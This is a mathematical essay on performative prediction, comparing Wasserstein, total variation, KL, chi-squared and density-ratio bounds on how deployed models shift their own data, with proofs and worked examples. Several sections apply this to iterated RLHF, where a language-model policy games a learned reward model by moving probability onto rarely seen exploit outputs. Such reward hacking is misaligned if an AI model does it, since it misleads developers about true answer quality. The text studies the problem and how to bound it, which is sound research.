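# Which distance between distributions should bound sensitivity when a policy moves into unseen outputs

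## Refitting loops and the distances used to bound them

Performative prediction is the part of machine-learning theory about models whose use changes the data they predict. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it is no longer the fastest. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematics of such cases. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something instead of describing something.

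The usual response to data that keep shifting is to refit the model on fresh data, deploy it, and refit again. Whether this process settles depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Proofs that it settles usually assume a sensitivity bound, which requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. Stating the bound requires choosing a distance between probability distributions. The candidate distances differ most when a model starts to produce data that earlier versions almost never produced. This can happen whenever an optimizer maximizes a learned score and finds outputs that the score overrates.

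### The distribution map and the refitting loop

A model's parameters θ are the list of numbers that fixes its behaviour, and ℓ(z; θ) is its loss, or error, on a data point z. The distribution map D assigns each θ a distribution D(θ), which is the distribution of the data that result from deploying that model. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

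Kehrenberg and colleagues state two assumptions behind the notation D(θ). The first is that D depends only on the deployed model, so a model produces the same data whether it is the first one deployed or the fiftieth. The second is that D(θ) describes the data after people have finished adjusting, which takes hours for traffic and perhaps years for loan applicants. Where history matters, theorists replace D with a transition map Tr(d, θ), which gives the next distribution from the current distribution d and the newly deployed model θ.

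Repeated refitting is then the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues call this refitting procedure repeated risk minimization. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so refitting leaves it unchanged.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss, on the data its own deployment produces, of all the models one could deploy. A stable model can differ from it. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin with a feature X of +1 or −1 that lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, while the model predicts ½ + θX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, these are 0.125 and about 0.167. The optimal model makes bolder predictions because they make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.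 Refitting never finds this model, since each refit takes the current data as given. A convergence proof for repeated refitting therefore shows where the loop stops, but we need further assumptions to show how good that stopping point is.

### A loop in one dimension

Let the data be single numbers from a normal distribution with mean εθ and variance 1, and let the loss be the squared error (z − θ)². The number with the smallest average squared distance to a set of data is their mean, so each refit gives

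θₜ₊₁ = εθₜ, and after t rounds θₜ = εᵗθ₀.

Starting from θ₀ = 8, the loop runs 8, 4, 2, 1 when ε = 0.5 and 8, −4, 2, −1 when ε = −0.5. Both sequences approach zero, the stable model. When ε = 1.5, the loop runs 8, 12, 18, 27 and keeps growing. The loop converges to zero only if |ε| < 1. When ε = 1, every model is stable and refitting changes nothing. When ε = −1, the loop alternates between 8 and −8 forever.

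Perdomo and colleagues give a version without noise, in which all the data sit at the single point 1 + εθ. The stable model is now 1/(1 − ε), and each refit multiplies the gap between any two models by ε. At ε = 1 there is no stable model, because each refit adds 1 to the previous model. The loop behaves the same with variance 1 as with variance zero, because only the movement of the mean affects it.

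Refitting can fail in a different way when the response is abrupt. In another of their examples, θ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is again squared error, and all the data sit at 0 if θ is at least ½ and at 1 if θ is smaller. The best fit to data at 0 is θ = 0, which moves the data to 1. The best fit is then θ = 1, which moves the data back to 0. The data never move by more than 1, so the response is not especially strong overall, but it all happens at one threshold, and no stable model exists. An optimizer that suddenly finds an exploit resembles this example more than the smooth one.

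### From a proxy and a policy to D(θ)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models, contains a loop of this kind. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The language model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and the reward model is a proxy for what people value. Proxies contain errors, and optimization tends to produce exploits, which are outputs that the proxy scores highly although their true value is low. A common example is a long, padded answer that scores highly only because of its length.

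In iterated RLHF the developers collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, refit the reward model and optimize again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, observe that the framework of performative prediction applies. The translation goes as follows:

- θ is the reward model's parameters.
- D(θ) is the distribution of prompts and answers that results when a policy optimizes against that reward model, together with people's judgements of the answers.
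- ℓ is the reward model's error in predicting those judgements.
- A stable reward model is one that comes out of a full round of optimization, judgement and refitting unchanged.

Wolf and colleagues infer that a stable reward model would not suffer from over-optimization. That seems right only if the reward model is flexible enough to represent people's judgements of the relevant answers. The best fit within a limited class of models can still overrate bad answers, and refitting will produce the same model each time.

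The theory also fits practice less closely than the translation suggests. D is memoryless only if each round restarts the policy from the same base policy. If training continues from the last round's policy, the outcome depends on earlier rounds and one needs a transition map. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds also departs from the theory, because the reward model then fits a mixture of old and new distributions instead of the latest D(θₜ). Yet pooling with a restart from the base policy was the most reliable method in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller reward models as proxies, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. With this method, over-optimization shrank from round to round, though some remained after four rounds.

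D(θ) can respond steeply to small changes in the proxy's scores. During training the policy maximizes the proxy's score minus a penalty, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is its probability of giving answer y and π₀(y) is the base policy's. The exact maximizer gives each answer its base probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, so raising one answer's score by 0.001 multiplies its odds against any other answer by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Actual training stops well short of the exact maximizer, but it pushes the policy in that direction.

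The paper concludes that small changes in the reward model can change the optimal policy a great deal, so the map is "generally not ε-sensitive" and the standard convergence proof does not apply. This remark is in an appendix, and no measurement supports it. It is also slightly too strong for the exact maximizer, because if two reward models differ by at most δ on every answer, the log-probabilities of the resulting policies differ by at most 2δ/β. The constant in this bound is of the order of 1/β, here ten thousand, which is too large to prove that the loop settles.

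### Exploits in an unseen region

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it gives positive probability. An unseen region is a set of outputs or situations that had zero or negligible probability under all earlier deployments. An exploit lies in an unseen region when the proxy gives high scores to answers that no earlier policy had a practical chance of producing. The training data contains no comparisons involving such answers, so the proxy extrapolates their scores, and those scores are still uncorrected when the optimizer raises the answers' probability.

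A language model normally gives every string of text some positive probability, and the exact maximizer above never gives probability to an answer whose base probability is zero, so strictly the support need not change at all. In a finite sample, though, negligible probability hardly differs from zero. Wolf and colleagues collect comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round, with two answers to each, and a type of answer with a one-in-a-million chance has about a 0.2% chance of appearing among those 2,000 answers.

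However, ordinary engineering choices do produce exact zeros. The same experiments generate answers with top-p sampling at 0.9, which at each step keeps only the most likely word fragments that together make up 90% of the probability. The reinforcement-learning stage has no such cut-off, so the policy can produce some answers during training that could not have occurred when the comparisons were collected.

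*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimization as a mismatch between the answers used to train the reward model and those the optimized policy produces. It finds that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited training data. More data from the base policy improves the reward model's scores on outputs that policy already produces. The same difficulty arises in the general theory. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), which bounds how well performative models generalize from samples, notes that a shift in the true distribution may require evaluating a model outside the original support.

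### Sensitivity with the distance left open

A distribution map has sensitivity at most ε if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

dist(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · d(θ, θ′).

The sensitivity is the smallest ε for which this holds. The definition requires a distance between distributions and a distance between models, and authors choose them differently. Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance W1 and the Euclidean distance between the models' parameters, and their convergence theorem depends on that choice. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, use total variation and leave the distance between models open. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, use chi-squared divergence and compare models by their predictions. Their bound, χ² ≤ ε‖f_θ − f_θ′‖², squares the distance between models because chi-squared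 divergence scales with the square of the shift for small smooth shifts.

KL divergence is used for a different purpose in this literature. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method that minimizes the worst-case loss over all distribution maps whose KL divergence from an estimated map stays below a fixed radius at each θ. The radius limits the error in the estimate of D(θ), but does not measure how fast D(θ) changes with θ.

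In a lending example from Mahrous and Di Pietro, a bound on sensitivity follows from how loans affect default. A bank lends to everyone whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is at least θ, and receiving a loan changes a person's probability of default by λ. Moving the threshold from θ to θ′ affects only applicants with scores between the two. If the density of scores never exceeds B, those applicants make up at most B|θ − θ′| of the population, so the total variation distance between the resulting distributions is at most λB|θ − θ′| and the sensitivity is at most λB. With λ = 0.2 and B = 2, the sensitivity is at most 0.4, so moving the threshold by 0.05 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.02.

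Sensitivity can be unbounded even when the distance is bounded. In the example with the threshold at ½, the data for θ = 0.499 and θ = 0.501 are 1 apart in both W1 and total variation. The models are 0.002 apart, so the ratio of the data distance to the model distance is 500, and closer pairs on either side of ½ make it arbitrarily large.

### The distances themselves

Let Q be the old distribution and P the new one, and let q(z) and p(z) be their probabilities for outcome z. For continuous data, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.

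**Wasserstein distance.** Think of P and Q as two heaps of earth of equal weight. Reshaping one into the other costs the mass moved times the distance it travels, where a ground distance d(z, z′) between single outcomes fixes the lengths. W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W1(P, Q) = the minimum average of d(Z, Z′) over all ways of pairing Z from P with Z′ from Q.

Equivalently, W1 is the largest difference between the averages under P and Q of any function whose value changes by at most d(z, z′) between z and z′. W1 is large when a lot of probability moves far, so shifting the whole distribution slightly is a small change even if every resulting outcome is new. In the one-dimensional loop, W1 equals |ε||θ − θ′|, so W1 sensitivity is the number that determines whether the loop converges. The ground distance d is obvious for numbers, but someone has to choose it for text. A variant, the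 Wasserstein-p distance, averages the p-th power of the distance and takes the p-th root, which gives longer moves more weight. *Performative Learning Theory* uses this variant for transition maps.

**Total variation.**

TV(P, Q) = the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|.

A change is large when a lot of probability moves, and moving it to a neighbouring outcome counts as much as moving it to a distant one.

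**KL divergence.**

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(z) log(p(z)/q(z)).

KL divergence is large when outcomes that are common now were rare before, though it grows slowly because of the logarithm. The RLHF penalty above, averaged over the policy's own answers, is β times this divergence. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the true score turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the base policy (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms).

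**Chi-squared divergence.**

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (p(z) − q(z))²/q(z).

Each term is the squared relative change in an outcome's probability, weighted by the old probability. The sum is large when some outcome has become many times more probable, and doubling that factor roughly quadruples the outcome's term. Decreases in probability add much less, since an outcome that disappears adds only its old probability q(z).

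**Maximum density ratio.**

M(P‖Q) = the maximum of p(z)/q(z) over all outcomes z.

Measured by density ratios, a change is large if even one outcome has become many times more probable, however small its probability. Density ratios are also used for correction. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* refits the reward model with importance weights, which multiply the influence of each old data point by such a ratio so that the old data stand in for a sample from the new policy. This method can't reweight an answer that never occurred in the old data, because there is no data point to multiply.

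These quantities part ways when the new distribution leaves the old support:

| Measure | P puts some, but not all, of its probability outside the support of Q | The supports do not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Finite if average ground distances are finite | Finite under the same condition |
| TV | Below 1 | 1, its maximum |
| KL(P‖Q) | Infinite | Infinite |
| χ²(P‖Q) | Infinite | Infinite |
| M(P‖Q) | Infinite | Infinite |

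The order of the arguments matters for the last three. KL(Q‖P) averages only over the old outcomes, so it can stay finite when the new policy adds outputs that never occurred before, as long as it still produces the old ones. A bound that uses this order can miss an exploit almost entirely.

Some of these values can also be infinite when the supports overlap. Two normal distributions with equal variance and different means both cover the whole number line, but their density ratio grows without limit in one tail. The loop with ε = 0.5 has no finite maximum density ratio, even though it settles quickly. The version without noise also settles, but any change in θ makes TV equal to 1 and KL and χ² infinite. For a language model that samples without a cut-off and has a limit on answer length, every entry in the table is finite, and its size depends on how improbable the new answers were under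 the base policy.

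## How one shift looks small in one distance and large in another

Two examples show how the distances can disagree. In shift A, a policy moves 1% of its probability to an output that it almost never produced before, much as an optimizer does when it finds an exploit. In shift B, all the probability sits on one point, and that point moves slightly. This resembles a whole population adjusting slightly in the same direction, as when every loan applicant reports a slightly higher income.

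### Shift A: 1% of the probability goes to a new output

Let Q be the old distribution, over outputs that are at most distance 1 apart. One of them, the exploit, has probability q = 10⁻¹². The new policy produces the exploit 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The exploit's probability therefore rises to about 0.01, and every other output loses 1% of its old probability. The measures come out as follows:

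- **TV** is 0.01, because no event changes in probability by more than the exploit itself does.
- **W1** is at most 0.01, because 1% of the mass travels a distance of at most 1. The exact value is 0.01 times the average distance from an old output to the exploit. If the exploit looks much like ordinary answers and that average is 0.1, W1 is only 0.001.
- **KL** is about 0.22. The exploit adds 0.01 × log(10¹⁰) ≈ 0.23, and the other outputs together subtract 0.01.
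- **χ²** is about 0.01²/10⁻¹² = 10⁸.
- **The maximum density ratio** is about 0.01/10⁻¹² = 10¹⁰.

If the exploit's old probability is exactly zero, TV and W1 keep their values and the other three become infinite.

KL depends only weakly on how rare the exploit was. As q falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁴, KL rises from 0.08 to 0.50, while χ² rises from 100 to 10²⁰. When q = 10⁻¹², even a policy that produces nothing but the exploit is only log(10¹²) ≈ 27.6 nats from the old one. A KL limit set just below the 200 or so nats at which Wolf and colleagues saw the true score turn negative would easily allow this exploit. With the arguments reversed, KL(Q‖P) and χ²(Q‖P) are both about 0.01, whether q is 10⁻¹² or zero.

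TV also does not measure how concentrated the added probability is. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) compares two distributions with a uniform one over ten outcomes. The first puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.1 on each of four others, and the second puts 0.2 on each of five. Both are at TV 0.5 from uniform, but their KL divergences are 1.075 and 0.693, and their χ² values work out to 3 and 1. An optimizer that settles on one exploit can therefore have the same TV from its starting distribution as one that spreads over five.

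A total variation (TV) distance of 0.01 limits the change in average loss to at most 0.01 when losses lie between 0 and 1, but it gives no limit if the loss on the exploit can be arbitrarily large.

### Shift B: a point mass moves by 0.01

Suppose every outcome was exactly 0 and is now exactly 0.01, a small step like those in the refitting loop without noise. W1 is 0.01, TV is 1, and KL, χ² and the maximum density ratio are infinite whichever distribution comes first. Halving the shift halves W1 and changes none of the others. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, concludes from such cases that TV can be too crude for distributions that put positive probability on single points.

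A shift like B can also happen in text. Suppose a model starts adding a one-word greeting that it never used before to the beginning of every answer. None of the new answers could have occurred earlier, so TV is 1. If the ground distance is the number of edited words divided by a maximum length of 1,000, W1 is 0.001.

The best-known published example comes from *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on training generative models, which spreads probability evenly along a vertical line segment and slides the segment sideways towards a target segment. As the gap closes, W1 goes to zero, while TV and KL in either order do not converge. *GAIT* (2019) shows that for a gap φ, W1 is |φ|, and KL is infinite in both orders unless φ is zero. This makes W1 a good training signal, because it shows whether the model is getting closer. But a small W1 may not mean that little has gone wrong, and *Performative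 Prediction with Neural Networks* builds a refitting loop that cycles forever on a moving point mass of this kind.

### Inequalities that hold for every shift

Gibbs and Su collect the standard bounds between these measures:

W1 ≤ diameter × TV

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

TV ≤ ½√χ²

KL ≤ log(1 + χ²)

Here the diameter is the largest ground distance between two outcomes. TV is also the smallest probability that Z and Z′ differ when we pair an outcome Z from P with an outcome Z′ from Q. The first bound follows because each pair that differs is at most one diameter apart. The second bound is Pinsker's inequality, and the third follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The fourth holds because 1 + χ² is the average density ratio under P and KL is the average of its logarithm, which can't exceed the logarithm of the average.

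The bounds can be very loose. In shift A, Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by 0.33, but TV is 0.01. The χ² bound on TV is 5,000, although TV never exceeds 1, and the χ² bound on KL is 18.4, when KL is 0.22. We can infer that TV and KL are small when χ² is small, but we can infer almost nothing about either when χ² is large.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) states the first bound for the Wasserstein-p distance, with the p-th root of TV in place of TV. With p = 2, shift A's distance could be up to 0.1, ten times the limit for W1.

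Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, use χ² to bound TV, and TV to bound W1, in refitting loops. If χ² is at most ε times the squared change in the model, then TV-sensitivity is at most ½√ε and W1-sensitivity is at most ½√ε times the diameter. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* also uses χ² to bound W1-sensitivity, with a constant √2 times larger.

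When a point mass moves in proportion to the model parameters θ, W1-sensitivity is finite but TV-sensitivity is unbounded. Li and Wai therefore understate the difference when they call the TV condition "slightly stronger" than the W1 condition. The distribution map in their synthetic experiment gives equal weight to 800 data points and moves all of them in proportion to θ, so almost any change in θ, however small, makes the TV distance equal to 1. They rely on the W1 condition for that experiment.

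### Where the reverse bounds fail, and what restores them

No general inequality holds in the other direction. The table lists the two shifts alongside the bounds. In it, q_min is the smallest probability of any outcome under the old distribution, and m and M are the smallest and largest density ratios.

| Measure | Shift A, q = 10⁻¹² | Shift A, q = 0 | Shift B | Bounds it gives on the others without extra conditions | Bounds on it that need an extra condition |
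|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 | 0.01 | None | W1 ≤ diameter × TV, if the diameter is finite |
| TV | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | None | TV ≤ W1/s, if different outcomes are at least s apart |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.22 | Infinite | Infinite | TV ≤ √(KL/2) | KL ≤ log(1 + 2TV²/q_min), if q_min > 0 |
| χ²(P‖Q) | 10⁸ | Infinite | Infinite | TV ≤ ½√χ², KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) | χ² ≤ 2TV²/q_min, if q_min > 0; χ² ≤ (M − m) × TV, if M is finite |
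| M(P‖Q) | 10¹⁰ | Infinite | Infinite | KL ≤ log M, χ² ≤ M − 1 | M ≤ 1 + TV/q_min, if q_min > 0 |

TV can bound W1 only when the space has finite diameter. Gibbs and Su cite an example in which a fraction 1/n of the mass moves from 0 to n. As n grows, TV falls to zero while W1 stays at 1.

**From W1 to TV.** A small W1 does not guarantee a small TV, as shift B shows. If distinct outcomes are at least s apart, however, any mass that moves must travel at least s, so TV ≤ W1/s. For text under the scaled edit distance above, s is only 0.001. The bound is then TV ≤ 1,000 × W1, which does not restrict TV once W1 reaches 0.001.

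W1 can also control TV when the distributions are smooth. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) reports that adding sufficiently smooth noise to both distributions is enough. If we add normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to both distributions in shift B, W1 remains 0.01, while TV drops from 1 to about 0.04, KL to 0.005 and χ² to about 0.01. Only the maximum density ratio stays infinite. *Rate estimates for weighted total variation norm in terms of Wasserstein distances* (2025) proves similar bounds for a version of TV that weights some outcomes more heavily, under assumptions about smoothness and how heavy the tails are.

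A cap on the density gives a weaker result. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that if one distribution's density never exceeds L, the probability of falling below any given threshold differs between the two distributions by at most √(2L × W1). With L = 1 and W1 = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14. It covers events defined by a threshold, such as a score above some level, but not arbitrary sets of outcomes.

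**From TV to KL and χ².** Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, point out that TV can be arbitrarily small while KL is finite but arbitrarily large. In Shift A, for KL to reach 10 with only 1% of the mass moving, the exploit's old probability must be about 10⁻⁴³⁷. A particular answer of 437 word fragments has this probability if each fragment has a one-in-ten chance given the ones before it.

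KL and χ² can be bounded again if every old probability is at least some floor, q_min. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, prove the two q_min bounds in the table, and *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) derives the same χ² bound. In shift A, with a floor of 10⁻¹², the bound on χ² is 2 × 10⁸, twice the true value. For whole answers, the floor is too low for the bound to be useful. A vocabulary of 50,000 fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 fragments, so the least likely string has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

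A cap on the density ratio works better. Binette (2018), in *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, derives the best possible bounds when all ratios lie between m and M. The one for χ² is in the table, and the one for KL is

KL ≤ TV × [M log M/(M − 1) − m log(1/m)/(1 − m)].

In shift A, m is 0.99 and M is 10¹⁰. The two formulas give 0.22 for KL and 10⁸ for χ², which are the actual values, so no other shift with the same TV and the same range of density ratios has a larger KL or χ².

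The gap between TV, KL and χ² also appears in processes that involve no exploit. Gibbs and Su describe a random walk on lists of n numbers, each with 2ⁿ possible values. All the numbers start at zero, and each step replaces one of them with a random value. With n = 1,000, the walk gets close to its limiting distribution within about 6,900 steps in TV and 13,800 in KL, but needs hundreds of thousands in χ². The cause is the same as in shift A. Late in the walk, there is still a small chance that some number remains at its starting value, which is extremely improbable under the limiting distribution.

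### Gradual entry into a rare region

Suppose changing the model by an amount x raises the exploit's probability by kx. TV is then kx, so TV-sensitivity is k. χ² is about (kx)²/q, so a bound of the form χ² ≤ εx² requires an ε of about k²/q. With k = 1 and q = 10⁻¹², TV-sensitivity is 1 and ε is about 10¹².

By the same formula, a χ² bound with ε = 1 lets the exploit's probability rise by at most √q, or one in a million, for each unit of change in the model. If q is zero, no finite ε allows the exploit to appear, however slowly.

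For KL, the constant depends on whether the bound is proportional to x or to x². A linear bound holds with a constant of about k log(1/q), which is 27.6 here. A quadratic bound needs a constant of about k²/(2q), because KL is roughly half of χ² for very small changes.

The way the exploit's share grows determines which rounds have a large χ². Suppose the model changes by 1 in total, over ten equal rounds, and the exploit's share goes from 10⁻¹² to 0.01. If the share rises by 0.001 each round, χ² is about a million in the first round. It is at most 0.001 in every later round, because each rise is then no larger than the share the exploit already has.

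If the share instead grows tenfold each round, the density ratio between successive deployments is always 10, and χ² between them never exceeds about 0.08. An estimate of ε from successive deployments would be about 8, while an estimate from the first and last deployments would be 10⁸.

TV and W1 obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first deployment to the last is at most the sum of the distances between rounds. KL and χ² do not. The assumption in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* covers every pair of models, so it excludes the tenfold route unless ε is at least 10⁸, but measurements on successive versions would not reveal that the route violates it.

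RLHF penalizes the KL divergence from the base policy. On the tenfold route, that divergence is 0.22 by the end. If developers make each round's policy the base for the next, RLHF instead penalizes ten separate divergences, which add up to only about 0.016.

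## The case for Wasserstein distance

People who game a classifier usually change their data only a little, because larger changes are harder to make. W1 stays small when they do this, even if the new data lie where there were no data before. This makes it a natural choice for the setting Perdomo and colleagues had in mind, where a bank refits its model and loan applicants adapt to each version.

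### Everyone shifts by ε times θ

In their simulation, the bank uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum θ·x of an applicant's features x into a probability of default. Applicants want a low probability, but changing their features takes effort. Each applicant chooses new features x′ to maximize

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

The first term rewards a lower predicted risk and the second penalizes change. Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − εθ, so everyone shifts by ε times θ in the direction that lowers the score. A small ε means a large penalty for change. The shift applies only to the three of ten features that applicants can alter: how much of their credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they have.

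If the bank replaces θ with θ′, each applicant's record moves by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. Pairing each applicant's old record with their new one is one way to turn the old distribution into the new one, so the W1 distance between them is also at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. The distribution map therefore has W1-sensitivity of at most ε, whatever the applicants' initial records.

The simulation uses 18,357 records as the whole population, so almost any change in the three weights makes TV equal to 1 and KL and χ² infinite, as in shift B. This loop therefore violates any finite sensitivity bound stated in these distances, although the applicants' response is mild and easy to predict.

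### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs two conditions on the loss ℓ(z; θ). Write ∇ℓ for its gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ.

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ. With a single parameter, this means that the second derivative is at least γ everywhere.
- The loss is β-jointly smooth. This means that ∇ℓ changes by at most β per unit of change in θ, and by at most β per unit of change in the data point z. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty weight in RLHF.)

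If the distribution map has W1-sensitivity ε and ε < γ/β, repeated refitting converges to a unique stable model from any starting point.

For the proof, let G(θ) be the model refitted on data from D(θ), and let R_θ(φ) be the average loss of a model φ on those data. For two deployed models θ and θ′, let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′). We want to show that a and b are closer together than θ and θ′.

**From models to gradients.** Since a minimizes R_θ, the gradient of R_θ is zero at a. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ per unit of distance from a. At b it must therefore have length at least γ‖a − b‖:

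γ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖∇R_θ(b)‖.

**From one gradient to a difference.** Since b minimizes R_θ′, the gradient of R_θ′ is zero at b, and subtracting it changes nothing:

‖∇R_θ(b)‖ = ‖∇R_θ(b) − ∇R_θ′(b)‖.

The right-hand side compares the averages of a single function, ∇ℓ(z; b), under D(θ) and D(θ′).

**From gradients to W1.** Pair the data points of D(θ) with those of D(θ′) in the cheapest way. Within each pair, ∇ℓ differs by at most β times the distance between the two points. The averages therefore differ by at most β times the average distance, which is W1:

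‖∇R_θ(b) − ∇R_θ′(b)‖ ≤ β · W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖.

Putting the steps together gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each refit shrinks the distance between any two models to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, and the distance to it after t rounds is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the initial distance. If the parameters must stay within a convex set, the gradients at a and b may not be zero, but the conditions for a minimum on that set lead to the same result. The bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction in distance after ten rounds if the factor is 0.5, and after about 690 rounds if it is 0.99.

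Only the last step uses W1, and that step doesn't require the gradient to be bounded. In the one-dimensional loop, the gradient of the squared error is 2(θ − z), which grows without limit as z moves away from θ. But it grows at a constant rate, so β = γ = 2 and the theorem gives a contraction factor of |ε|, the same factor as in the loop.

W1 also helps to show how close the stable model is to the optimal one. If the loss itself changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the two models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, so refitting is guaranteed to stop near the best model when the response is weak.

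The theorem assumes that the bank sees the whole distribution. When the bank has only samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ε < γ/(2β) and prove that the models end up within a distance r of the stable one if the sample size grows in proportion to 1/(εr)ᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions of the data. With ten features and an outcome, m is 11, so halving r multiplies the required sample by 2¹¹, or 2,048. The requirement grows this fast because, in many dimensions, the W1 distance between a sample and the true distribution shrinks very slowly as the sample grows.

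### How sharp the threshold is

The squared-error loop fails to settle once |ε| reaches γ/β = 1, so no theorem that uses only these constants can allow a larger ε. A cleverer procedure than refitting is unlikely to solve the problem in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that slightly above εβ/γ = 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient algorithm.

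Their construction puts all the data at one point, g(θ), and uses a loss for which the best fit is that point. A stable model is then a fixed point of g, a model for which g(θ) = θ. Now take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and let

g(θ) = (1 − s)θ + sT(θ)

for a small number s. The maps g and T have the same fixed points, but the W1-sensitivity of g exceeds 1 by at most s times the Lipschitz constant of T, the most that T's output can change per unit of change in θ. The problem stays hard even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly, provided that each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. How far above 1 the difficulty begins depends on the accuracy required, and they give an efficient algorithm for a very narrow band above 1.

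This is good evidence that W1-sensitivity, combined with γ and β, reflects the problem itself and not only the proof technique. Some loops can still settle when ε is well above the threshold. In the credit simulation, γ is about 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the theorem requires an ε below 0.027. Perdomo and colleagues tried 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000, and only the first meets that requirement. Refitting settled within a few rounds for the smaller values and diverged for the larger ones.

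Strong convexity is harder to do without. If the loss is linear in θ, the best fit lies at one end of the allowed range. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which refitting jumps between the two ends however small ε is. Neural networks, including most reward models, do not have strongly convex losses. Penalizing large parameters can raise γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to guarantee convergence may remove the stable models worth finding. Li and Wai study what W1 can guarantee for non-convex losses.

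### When the gradient is steep between old and new data

The proof covers data in unseen regions only because it assumes that the loss is smooth there. Perdomo and colleagues require joint smoothness on the union of the supports of D(θ) over all models θ. This union includes every outcome that any model could produce, even a model no one has deployed.

They also show what can happen without smoothness. Let the data sit at y = εθ, and let the loss be

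C · max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)².

With γ = 1, ε = 0.1 and C = 40, a model at θ = 2 puts the data at 0.2. The best fit is then θ = −5, which puts the data at −0.5, and the best fit to those data is θ = 2 again. The model alternates between these two values forever, although the loss is strongly convex and the W1-sensitivity is only 0.1. This happens because the first part of the gradient is 40y when yθ is above −1 and zero when it is below, so the gradient jumps at the boundary. Weakening the response does not rule out cycles, because for every positive ε some C produces one like this. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* shows a similar cycle caused by a steep predictor.

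The loop can fail even if the gradient does not jump. Suppose the model is a single number θ that predicts a quantity h(z), with loss ½(θ − h(z))². The quantity h is 0 in the old region and H in an unseen region at ground distance 0.1. Each increase of 1 in θ moves another 1% of the outputs into the unseen region, until all have moved. The W1-sensitivity is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The best fit is the average of h, so each refit multiplies θ by 0.01H until all the outputs have moved.

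| H | Steepness between the regions | W1-sensitivity | Factor per refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 2 |

The theorem gives the right answer in every row, because β is the steepness and γ is 1. But we need to know β to use it. Data from the old region contain no information about H, so collecting more of them won't help us predict whether each refit will shrink θ a thousandfold or double it.

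Perdomo and colleagues count the outcome as part of the data point. If we likewise treat h(z) as a coordinate of the data, β falls to 1. But when H is large, an output that enters the unseen region now moves a distance of about H instead of 0.1, so the W1-sensitivity ε rises to about 0.01H. εβ/γ hardly changes, because the unknown steepness has moved from β to ε.

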